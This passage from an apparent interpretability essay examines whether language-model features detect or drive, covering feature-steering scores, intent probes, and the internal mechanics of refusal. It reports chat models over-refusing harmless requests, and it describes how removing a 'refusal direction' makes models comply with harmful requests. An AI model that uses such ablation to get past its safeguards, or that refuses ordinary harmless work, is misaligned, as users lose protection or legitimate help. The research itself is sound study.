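For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 passages on which the feature was strongly active and noted the token at its peak in each. The score is the fraction of these peak tokens, $T$, that are also on the list:

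$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and added to the feature's activity ten times the activity of the most active feature. They then found the token on the list that ranked highest in the model's predictions, $\ell^*$, and combined its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

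The output score is in effect the rise in the probability of a single token, because the rank makes almost no difference. A token that ranks $r$th can't have a probability above $1/r$, so its probability is already tiny by the time the bracket falls noticeably below 1. In a vocabulary of 200,000, for example, the bracket falls to 0.99 only at rank 2,000, where the probability is at most 0.0005.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this was reversed. In between, both scores were low. When Arad and colleagues plotted one score against the other, most features lay close to one of the axes, and only a few hybrid features scored high on both. The table shows a clear example of each type, followed by three hybrids, all from Gemma 2 2B.

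| Top lens tokens | Layer | Input score | Output score | What the model wrote under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of "primary" | 8 | 0.822 | 0.000005 | "school", many times in a row |
| Forms of "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.808 | A sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess |
| Forms of "contact" | 18 | 0.867 | 0.215 | "lenses", several times |
| Forms of "enter" | 13 | 0.778 | 0.387 | "into", several times |
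| Forms of "have" | 3 | 0.911 | 0.126 | "been", in the wrong place |

With the "hair" feature at a moderate strength, the model wrote coherent text about hair, and at a high strength it repeated the word "hair". With the "primary" feature at a moderate strength, the model wrote about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues count as no effect. At a high strength it wrote "school" over and over, as it would if it had been given a false description of the text in which the previous word was "primary".

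The hybrids look more like "primary" than like "hair". When the researchers amplified the "contact" feature, the model wrote a word that commonly follows "contact". They checked whether this was general using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The PMI between the top lens token and the words in the generated text was negative on average for features with a high output score and a low input score, because the model mostly repeated the top token and a word seldom follows itself. The PMI was clearly higher for features with a high input score, whatever their output score. Arad and colleagues conclude that hybrids may be worse for steering. Hybrids may also be the best examples in this data of Millikan's hen call, since what the feature detects ("contact") and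 what it promotes ("lenses") are different but fit together. The forecast view explains them equally well, because "lenses" is a good guess after "contact".

### What the input score does not count

Arad and colleagues' scores are well suited to finding features that are useful for steering, but not to deciding whether output features have descriptive content. The input score counts detection only when the tokens that activate a feature are also tokens that it promotes. A feature that is always active on "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" would have an input score of 0 if it didn't also promote "Dallas". A feature whose activity follows no pattern would get the same score. The "hair" feature also has an input score of 0, but it could be active on words like "blonde" and "curly", which would make it quite a good detector of the places where "hair" fits.

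To score high on both measures, a feature has to be active on a word and also push the model to write that word, or another on the same list, next. Pretraining does little to encourage such features, because a push toward repeating the current word lowers the loss only where the word does repeat. The "contact" feature is an exception because "lenses", which often follows "contact", is further down its list. Given the definitions and the statistics of English, we'd therefore expect hybrids to be about this rare even if every output feature describes something.

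The output score has a similar gap. The top entries on the "primary" feature's list are all forms of "primary", so a rise in the probability of "school" apparently doesn't count. Later layers turned the state into "school", and the logit lens skips those layers. The "Texas" features in the Dallas circuit also act mainly by exciting other features. A feature like this would probably score low on both measures, as Arad and colleagues found for features in the middle layers.

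### Describing a feature from both ends

A better way to test whether detecting and driving separate is to describe independently what activates a feature and what it promotes, then compare the meanings. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this for features from several models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promoted the idea of war. Neither description alone explains the feature's role, which is to lead the model to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

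Researchers wrote some feature descriptions from the passages that activate a feature and others from the feature's effects on the model's output, then ran two tests on both kinds. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test, with the largest gaps reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, with one exception on the input test.

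Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features. In 41 per cent they were similar. In 23 per cent they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade war feature, and in another 23 per cent the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the activating passages. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. So what a feature detects and what it promotes are usually related in meaning.

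Their experiment on "dead" features, for which Neuronpedia had found no activating passage, also supports this. Starting only from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, the researchers built candidate inputs that activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream but only 9 per cent of those from MLP outputs. In most of the successful cases, the input was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. For many residual-stream features, knowing what they drive was enough to work out what they detect. Some of this agreement between detecting and driving is a by-product of how SAEs are trained.

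Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, repeated the comparison with an automated agent that tests and revises its own descriptions of features. They took 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B and kept the 215 whose input and output descriptions both passed their tests. A description passed if at least 80 per cent of the inputs it covered activated the feature and at least 80 per cent of closely related inputs it did not cover left the feature inactive. The agent measured effects by amplifying each feature in passages that normally activate it, which are closer to the feature's ordinary conditions than a fixed neutral prompt.

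| Relation between the two ends | Share of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Active on construction materials, promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different concepts with a clear link | 63.7% | Active on tourism, promotes "Malibu" and "Puglia" |
| No link established | 7.0% | Active on "progress", promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

Arad and colleagues' input score would be near zero for the tourism feature if "tourism" isn't among the tokens it promotes. Nearly two thirds of the features in this sample are of that general type. The sorting has some weaknesses. A language model helped classify the pairs, with the researchers reviewing its decisions, and it's easy to find a link between two concepts after the fact. One published example counts "alone" and "horrible" as linked. But even with much stricter sorting, it would be hard to conclude from these results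 that features either detect or drive.

A feature that detects tourism and promotes "Malibu" may have only one content. On the forecast view, it might only raise the odds of resort names in texts about travel. To find out whether the model uses detection and promotion separately, we can apply the same component-by-component test as for pushmi-pullyu representations.

### Choosing features that steer

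The output score has a practical use in steering. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the user's instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formula that combines the three ratings:

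$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a 0 in any category makes the overall score 0, as when text repeats "hair" and ignores the question. SAE features scored well below prompting the model to include the concept on AxBench. Arad and colleagues suspected that the benchmark had paired many concepts with features that detect them but don't promote them. They reran the benchmark on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and dropped the features with low output scores.

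| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains extra weights on examples of the concept | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| All SAE features, in Arad and colleagues' run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| All SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The reported gain of nearly threefold compares the filtered result with AxBench's original figures. Relative to the paper's own unfiltered run, the score rises by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Lower thresholds gave much smaller gains at layer 20 (0.325, 0.373 and 0.338), so most of the improvement there came from the features with the highest scores. The filter also removes a concept when it removes the concept's feature, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the figures for prompting and LoRA.

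Even so, the result is better evidence than their first steering experiment, which counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in the text. The output score uses the same list, so the two were likely to agree. In AxBench, a separate judge looks for a concept that someone else has named. The gain shows that we often can't tell from a label based on what activates a feature whether amplifying the feature will produce the labelled concept.

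The output-score filter's gain on the 9B model may not carry over to other models. Liu and colleagues later tried the filter on 500 AxBench pairs at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They compared methods by their average score as the filter keeps more or fewer pairs. Their own method, which uses descriptions of both ends, scored 30.5 per cent higher than the output-score filter and 23.2 per cent higher than no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter on this model, though Liu and colleagues had an interest in beating it.

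Jørgensen and Hansen first looked for features that detect concepts, using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users label their own posts with tags such as "baseball". For each feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and looked for a tag that this fraction predicted well. Among the pairs of feature and tag with an output score above 0.001, they kept the best 50. Steering with these features performed nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. They were also surprised by how well features selected only by what activates them caused their labelled concepts.

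A feature that detects a topic often also drives the model to write about it. When researchers amplify a feature that is active throughout posts about baseball, the model writes about baseball. The feature can have this effect even if its content is purely descriptive, as the flattery feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does.

Ranking features by activity can also miss ones that steer the model. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested methods that rank features by how differently they are active on positive and negative examples, such as cheerful and gloomy text, and steer with the top of the ranking. When they replaced half of the top 100 features with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones, some of the resulting sets steered better. Their explanation is that an SAE often splits one concept among several features with similar directions.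 These features push the model in much the same way, even though some are strongly active on the examples and others hardly at all. Whether a feature that steers toward a concept also detects it can therefore depend on how the SAE happened to divide the concept.

### Detecting an intent without acting on it

A model's internal state can also carry information that would be useful for its reply but has no visible effect on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Alex Kwon studied people who share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Each message ended with the same words, for example, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only an earlier sentence showed which response the sender wanted.

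Kwon trained a linear classifier on the model's state just before it replied, then tested the classifier on wordings it had not seen. It identified the sender's wish every time at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, while a classifier that used only the words of the message scored 48 per cent, no better than chance. The first classifier did equally well on five other models, and almost as well on versions of two of them that had only been pretrained. Yet when senders wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B replied without unrequested feedback only 65 per cent of the time. The other models ranged from 57 to 93 per cent, and three of the six had a substantial gap between what the classifier could detect and how the model replied.

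Steering closed most of that gap. Pushing Qwen2.5-3B toward "recognition" at layer 30 raised its rate to 98 per cent. None of the 48 random directions of the same size that Kwon tested shifted the replies as much, although the best came close (13 on Kwon's measure, against 14 for the real direction). Layer 24, where the classifier was perfect, was too early for steering to work. Kwon concludes that these models represent the sender's intent more reliably than they act on it.

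The experiment shows clearly that a researcher can find information in a model that isn't guiding its reply. It's less clear whether the same state both detects the intent and fails to drive the reply. The direction that separated the average states for the two kinds of message at layer 24 didn't steer the model. A direction from a classifier at a later layer did, but Kwon didn't test whether the layer or the type of direction made the difference. Kwon also notes that classifiers often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, even for information the model uses.

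The same push also cut the rate at which the two smaller Qwen models gave criticism to senders who had asked for it, from 77 and 80 per cent to 7 and 12. This would happen if the push made the models believe, wrongly, that the sender wanted recognition, or if it acted as an instruction not to give feedback. Kwon favours the first explanation, because the direction has little in common with one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. The cosine between them, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.09 and 0.13. But random directions reached 0.09, and a low cosine in a space with thousands of dimensions is weak evidence that two directions have different effects.

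Kwon also reports that steering failed on messages from people who wanted either a sympathetic hearing or a solution. The classifier identified the intent in 71 to 86 per cent of cases, but steering changed the replies no more than random directions did. Without the comparison to random directions, steering could have looked successful.

### What a strong push can show

Most of the evidence about what features drive comes from amplifying them well beyond their normal range. Ronge and colleagues note that researchers treat successful steering of this kind as confirmation that their automatic labels are right. For example, Templeton and colleagues set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its highest observed value and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby shop. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

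An extreme push, however, produces an interpretable result for any direction. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final vector to a roughly fixed size $c$. If researchers add $\alpha$ units of a direction $\mathbf{d}$ to a final vector $\mathbf{x}$, the logits are roughly

$$\mathbf{z} = c\,W_U\,\frac{\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}\rVert} \;\longrightarrow\; c\,W_U\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

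As the push $\alpha\mathbf{d}$ grows, the prompt's contribution, $\mathbf{x}$, disappears from the rescaled vector. Suppose $\mathbf{x}$ has length 100 and is at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$, which has length 1. With $\alpha = 10$, the rescaled vector keeps 99.5 per cent of the prompt's contribution. With $\alpha = 100$ it keeps 71 per cent, and with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ only 10 per cent. The same thing eventually happens when the push is applied in an earlier layer, because each later layer also rescales its input, so what it adds stays limited while the push grows. In the limit, the model writes the tokens that the logit lens lists for that direction, whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues make the same point when they call the effects of sufficiently strong interventions trivially interpretable.

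"Hair hair hair" is therefore poor evidence about the "hair" feature's function, since steering with a random direction whose top token was "hair" would produce the same output. "School school school" is more informative, even though Arad and colleagues present it as a failure of steering. The "primary" feature's direction points toward forms of "primary", so if steering had overwhelmed everything else, the model would have written "primary". It mostly wrote "school", so the later layers were still processing the state and treating it as the word "primary".

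Steering can also make a feature active at times when it would normally be inactive. The "philosophy" feature in Qwen3-1.7B is active on about one token in a thousand, whereas most steering methods act on every token. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) argue in *Right Token, Right Time* that many tokens already fit the target, so steering them adds little but still moves the model's state away from those that occurred in training and makes the text less fluent. They get better results by steering only some tokens, chosen by how far the text has strayed from the target. For a feature that works like a plan, such as Haiku's "green" feature at the line break, steering at every token would tell us almost nothing about what the feature normally does.

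There are ways to make steering better evidence. Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength, which they measure by how far the push moves the model's predictions:

$$\text{strength} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{p'_t}\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ without the push, $p'_t$ is the probability with it, and the average is over prompts. At equal strength, SAE features still had more interpretable effects than random directions, so the strength of the push alone doesn't explain the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also matched strengths in this way.

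None of this shows that a feature's effect is its function. On Millikan's theory, a feature gets its function from what it did in training, where it was never ten times as active as the strongest feature in the text. Ward's account leaves more room for unusual experiments, because she asks what a state could bring about. But her examples change the circumstances, such as by putting an obstacle in front of the monkey's hand, and leave the state as it is.

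Interventions that stay within a feature's normal range are therefore more informative than their modest effects suggest. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features comes closer to that range, although Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to inject the new features at high strength. Setting a feature to zero also stays within the range, since almost every feature is at zero on almost every token. Arad and colleagues only amplified the "hair" feature. If setting it to zero in passages where it is normally active made "hair" much less likely there, that would be direct evidence that the feature normally promotes the word.

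## Refusal as a test case

Refusal tests the four views more clearly than words like "hair" or "Austin" do, because what the model detects is easier to separate from what it does. "This request is harmful" is a description and "decline this request" is an instruction, and chat models can get one right and the other wrong. They sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, and sometimes comply with harmful ones. Researchers can use these mismatches to check whether an internal state correlates with the request's harmfulness or with the refusal.

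### One direction in many models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, the paper identified candidate directions that separated the model's activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones, then chose one by its effect on refusals. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. The paper concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, and it became known as the refusal direction.

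The experiment did not establish what the refusal direction represents, although its name suggests an instruction. The models normally refused the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harm, refusal or both.

One published example seems to suggest that the direction represents harm. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally listed them. With the direction added, it declined and explained that yoga could be dangerous. Perhaps the direction made the model represent yoga as harmful, as a false description would. But refusals usually come with a reason, so after writing that it was unable to help, the model may simply have added a typical one. The main measure of refusal couldn't distinguish these explanations, because it counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

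### Many directions with one effect

Later work found that refusal does not depend on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes whole families of directions that control it. Each family is a cone, made up of every mixture

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf{b}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $k$ basis directions $\mathbf{b}_i$ at right angles to one another. The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, so every mixture pushes toward refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and checked them by drawing 256 directions from each.

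Directions at right angles in such a cone have the same effect, so a low cosine similarity between two directions is poor evidence that they differ in content.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned harmful requests, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a human being. The directions for these kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering Gemma 2 9B along any of them made it refuse 92 to 100 per cent of harmful test prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of harmless ones. On an older Qwen model, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, but most of the others worked about as well as on Gemma.

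The directions produced different kinds of refusal. The one for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests led it to express confusion briefly. Directions from safety datasets led it to mention harm, illegality or moral objections.

To find out why such different directions had the same effect, Joad and colleagues looked for SAE features that are active more often before refusals than before helpful answers. For each feature they computed

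$$\Delta = f_{\text{refused}} - f_{\text{answered}}$$

where $f_{\text{refused}}$ is the fraction of correctly refused prompts on which the feature is active and $f_{\text{answered}}$ is the same fraction for correctly answered harmless ones. They read the activity at the token just before the reply. Pushing along the average direction of the ten highest-scoring features caused refusals, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. A small core of features served most kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others was specific to particular styles or subjects.

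Some of the core features looked like harm features in one dataset and like features for missing abilities in another. Harmful requests and requests beyond the model's abilities have little in common except that the model is about to decline them, so these features seem to concern the refusal itself, whether as a forecast, an instruction or a plain cause. If the features instead described the request, the description would have to be a growing list such as "harmful, or beyond my abilities, or unclear". The context reading of "say Austin" was unattractive for the same reason.

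### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the mismatched cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, in chat versions with 7 or 8 billion weights. Chat software places a few fixed tokens after each request to mark where the reply should begin. The researchers compared each model's state at the last token of the request with its state at the last of these fixed tokens. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request.

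At each position they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model had refused, and separately for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then scored other requests by which average their state $\mathbf{h}$ resembled more:

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score puts a request on the refused and harmful side. The two groups differ in both harm and outcome, so the averages alone don't show which one matters. The mismatched requests, which are harmful but answered or harmless but refused, do show this.

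| Request | Nearer group at the end of the request | Nearer group just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

On average, the model's state at the end of the request correlates with the request's harmfulness, and its state just before the reply correlates with whether it is about to refuse. This held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the refusal signal appeared only in later layers.

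The researchers then defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the first position, and a refusal direction as the difference between the refused and accepted averages at the second. Both directions made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94 per cent of cases for the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The average cosine between the two directions was low, about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the cosine between the refusal direction and the states of new requests averaged 0.57 if the model refused them and −0.14 if it accepted them.

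These results would also fit two directions in one refusal cone. A more informative experiment asked the model whether a request could cause harm, instead of having it answer the request. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering that makes a request seem more harmful should then produce "Certainly", even though the word sounds agreeable, while steering toward refusal should not. The results below are for Qwen2, and the other models behaved similarly.

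| Request and normal answer | Push | Answer after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, "No" | Toward harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless, "No" | Toward refusal | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless, "No" | Away from refusal | Tends toward agreement |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | Away from refusal | Doesn't become "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement both ways. The refusal results are harder to interpret, because an unchanged answer could also mean that the push did nothing. The third row shows that the refusal direction did have an effect. Pushing away from refusal made the model more likely to answer "Certainly", even though the request was harmless and "Certainly" now meant that it was dangerous. This is hard to explain if the direction represents harm, because moving away from harm should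 have made "No" more likely. The direction seems more likely to shift the model between agreeable and declining words, whatever they mean.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the changed-question test on two newer models, with only partial success. Pushing along the harmfulness direction flipped 33 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's. But in a second Llama test, which used pushes of matched size and compared them with random directions, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers and moved them slightly toward "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for Llama.

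### Why the mismatches favour two vehicles

Neurologists infer separate systems from a double dissociation, as when one patient can understand speech but not produce it and another can produce it but not understand it. If one state in a language model carried both "this is harmful" and "decline", the model couldn't represent one without the other. Zhao and colleagues found that each occurs without the other. Harmless requests the models refused had low harmfulness scores, and many harmful requests they accepted had high ones. Even after further training led the models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness scores barely changed.

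The experiments with pushes gave less symmetrical results. A push toward refusal changed the reply without making the model judge harmless requests as harmful. A push toward harmfulness changed both the judgement and the reply, as expected if the judgement contributes to refusal. The evidence fits a causal chain of two vehicles, in which a descriptive state feeds a later state that governs the reply.

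*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo and colleagues, 2025) separated features specific to certain kinds of harm from features common to many refusals. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features much more than suppressing random features did. It also made refusal less likely.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar order in the layers of a multilingual model. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was greatest at layer 9. The change in the model's state that accompanied refusal was small at that layer, but its length grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. The middle layers represented harm in much the same way across languages, but the model's refusals varied by language. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, affected refusal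 words, but the effect faded before the output, so detecting harm didn't automatically lead to refusal.

A detector built on the harmfulness score also shows how much of this information goes unused. It was more accurate than Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, in 11 of 15 comparisons on difficult requests, and equally accurate in one. The changed-question experiment showed that a model can still use the information when the question requires it.

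### What refusal takes into account

If the refusal state uses a description of the request, it's natural to ask how much of the description it uses. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in the version of OLMo-3 with 7 billion weights, using 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. He replaced the model's state just before the reply with its state on the paired request and measured how far this moved both the refusal and the moral judgement. He then restricted the swap to the $k$ most important directions of a set that represents moral content, and calculated

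$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of swapping only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of the full swap}}$$

| Directions swapped ($k$) | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Adding moral directions beyond the third changed the judgement further but not the refusal. Swapping only a direction for harm had about the same effect on refusal, 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on perceived harm and little on the rest of what the model represents about right and wrong. If so, the model uses a good deal of moral description when judging but not when deciding whether to refuse.

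The evidence for the gap is weaker than the table suggests. The 95 per cent interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 also rarely refuses, and in one test it refused in only about 17 per cent of the most severe cases. The finding doesn't hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, and Qwen2.5 7B fell between OLMo-3 and Llama. What triggers a refusal probably depends on how the developer trained the model.

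Training history also matters because function-based theories tie content to it. In OLMo-3, the moral directions were almost complete by the end of pretraining. The refusal direction in the finished model, however, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, about twice what matched random directions produce. Pretrained models can already refuse some requests, as Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024, so post-training doesn't create the behaviour from nothing. But in OLMo-3 it seems to have built a largely new refusal direction.

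Claude 3.5 Haiku seems similar. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in software, that are mostly active in ordinary text. These excite more general "harmful request" features, which are typically active when a user asks the Assistant for something harmful. The general features then excite refusal features in later layers. When the researchers extracted features using only pretraining text, they found very few for refusal. They suggest that pretraining teaches the model many separate categories of harm, and that post-training connects these to a general group of features that triggers refusals.

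The connection between a request and a refusal can involve some reasoning. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but declines to write one for using them together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

### Refusing by default

Chat models also decline when they don't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, and Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. In the attribution graph, features related to sport pushed toward the name of a sport, while a stronger group of "can't answer" features pushed toward the apology.

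The "can't answer" group is active by default. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the Assistant excite it directly, and features for unfamiliar names add to its activation. The model answers a question when other features suppress the group. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed it, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

To test the circuit, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". They expected that activating the "unknown name" features would make Haiku decline the Jordan question, but it didn't. They also generally had to push the features far beyond their normal activity. They take this as a sign that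 the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

The circuit can also go wrong without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them increased the activity of the "can't answer" group until the model declined. For a less famous researcher, these features stayed inactive and the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper. Haiku apparently treated recognising Karpathy's name as knowing his papers.

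*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and had shown that these features affect whether a model judges itself able to answer. Lindsey and colleagues confirm this and describe the circuit in Haiku, where refusal is active by default and recognising the subject cancels it. A circuit could in principle work the other way, with an "unknown" feature detecting ignorance and starting the refusal.

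Several results indicate that being unable to answer is distinct from refusing on grounds of harm. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but 30 to 50 per cent of refusals on other grounds, such as missing information or abilities, remained. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compared the direction for recognising that a question has no possible answer with the safety-refusal direction across 11 models, and found an average cosine of 0.087. Recognition was better aligned, at 0.40, with a direction for behaving as though the question was invalid. But in each set of 50 unanswerable questions, no reply consisted only of a refusal, so here a model can detect that it should decline and still answer.

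### What each view says about the three states

The four views disagree about each of the states in these circuits.

| View | "Harmful request" | "Can't answer" | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description or forecast | The request is harmful | The model lacks the answer | A refusal comes next |
| Instruction | Turn this request down | Say that you can't answer | Decline |
| Both at once | Harmful, so turn it down | No answer here, so say so | A refusal is coming, and is to come |
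| Cause without content | Switches on refusal features | Makes an apology likely | Makes declining words likely |

The harmfulness direction in Qwen2 is the clearest case, and it best fits the descriptive view. Steering the model along this direction makes it refuse when it is answering a request, but say "Certainly" when it is judging whether a request is harmful. Neither an instruction to decline nor a trigger with a fixed effect would explain both responses. The result also counts against a pushmi-pullyu representation, on the strict reading, because in the judging task the model uses the description without moving toward refusal.

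This verdict may not hold for Haiku's "harmful request" group. That group is mostly active in conversations with the Assistant, where a harmful request is also one to refuse. If post-training formed the group, it probably persisted because it contributed to refusals. Like the hen's food call, it may combine a description with a matching instruction, and the network may never use one without the other. One could test this by asking Haiku to sort requests into harmful and harmless for a moderator, without carrying any of them out. If the group is active and Haiku's sorting depends on it, the model can use the description alone. If Haiku sorts with a different set of features, the group is either a pushmi-pullyu representation or something more purely directive.

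In the circuit for unknown answers, the "known answer" features seem to be the main descriptive ones. They can be false, as they were for Karpathy, and the model's mistake follows from the falsehood just as a person's would. The "can't answer" features fit the descriptive view less well. They start out active whatever the question is, so only the activity that remains after inhibition carries information about whether the model knows the answer. It is simpler to treat them as a standing push to decline, which other features can cancel, than as a presumption like a court's presumption of innocence. They also respond when the Assistant questions the premise of a question or says it has too little information, which are things the Assistant does more than conditions it is in.

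The replies "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" are slight evidence that this push can produce the same result in different ways. The user had asked for one word, which ruled out a full apology. With either reply, the model declines to answer and stays within the limit. But the researchers produced these replies by inhibiting the "known answer" features, and the replies occurred only some of the time, so they don't show how the "can't answer" group normally works.

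The remaining candidate, the refusal direction, is hard to read as a description of the request, because it accompanies refusal even when the request is harmless. It could still be a forecast that the Assistant will decline. The model's state just before the reply predicts refusals quite accurately, including mistaken ones. The direction's origin in post-training doesn't rule out a forecast, because supervised fine-tuning also rewards prediction. But the direction's established effect is on what the model writes, and the model isn't known to use the direction as information, which counts against the forecast reading.

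That leaves an instruction or a trigger, which Ward's test should separate. To pass, a single state must lead to refusal in different ways in different circumstances, so it isn't enough that the model can refuse in many ways. Joad and colleagues found different styles of refusal by pushing along different directions. This shows that different states lead to refusals in different words, but it is little evidence about whether any one state could lead to refusal in several ways.

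Refusals after the same push are better evidence. When Gemma refused to discuss yoga, it gave a reason specific to that request, that poses can strain the body. But the direction may have produced only the first few words, which the model then continued as it would any refusal. Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude's refusals very often start with "I", and they used that word as a proxy for the decision to refuse. If the refusal direction affects only the opening words, it is a trigger in the same way as a "say Austin" feature in the last layer. The changed-question experiment supports this interpretation, since pushing away from refusal affected "No" and "Certainly" when neither word declined anything.

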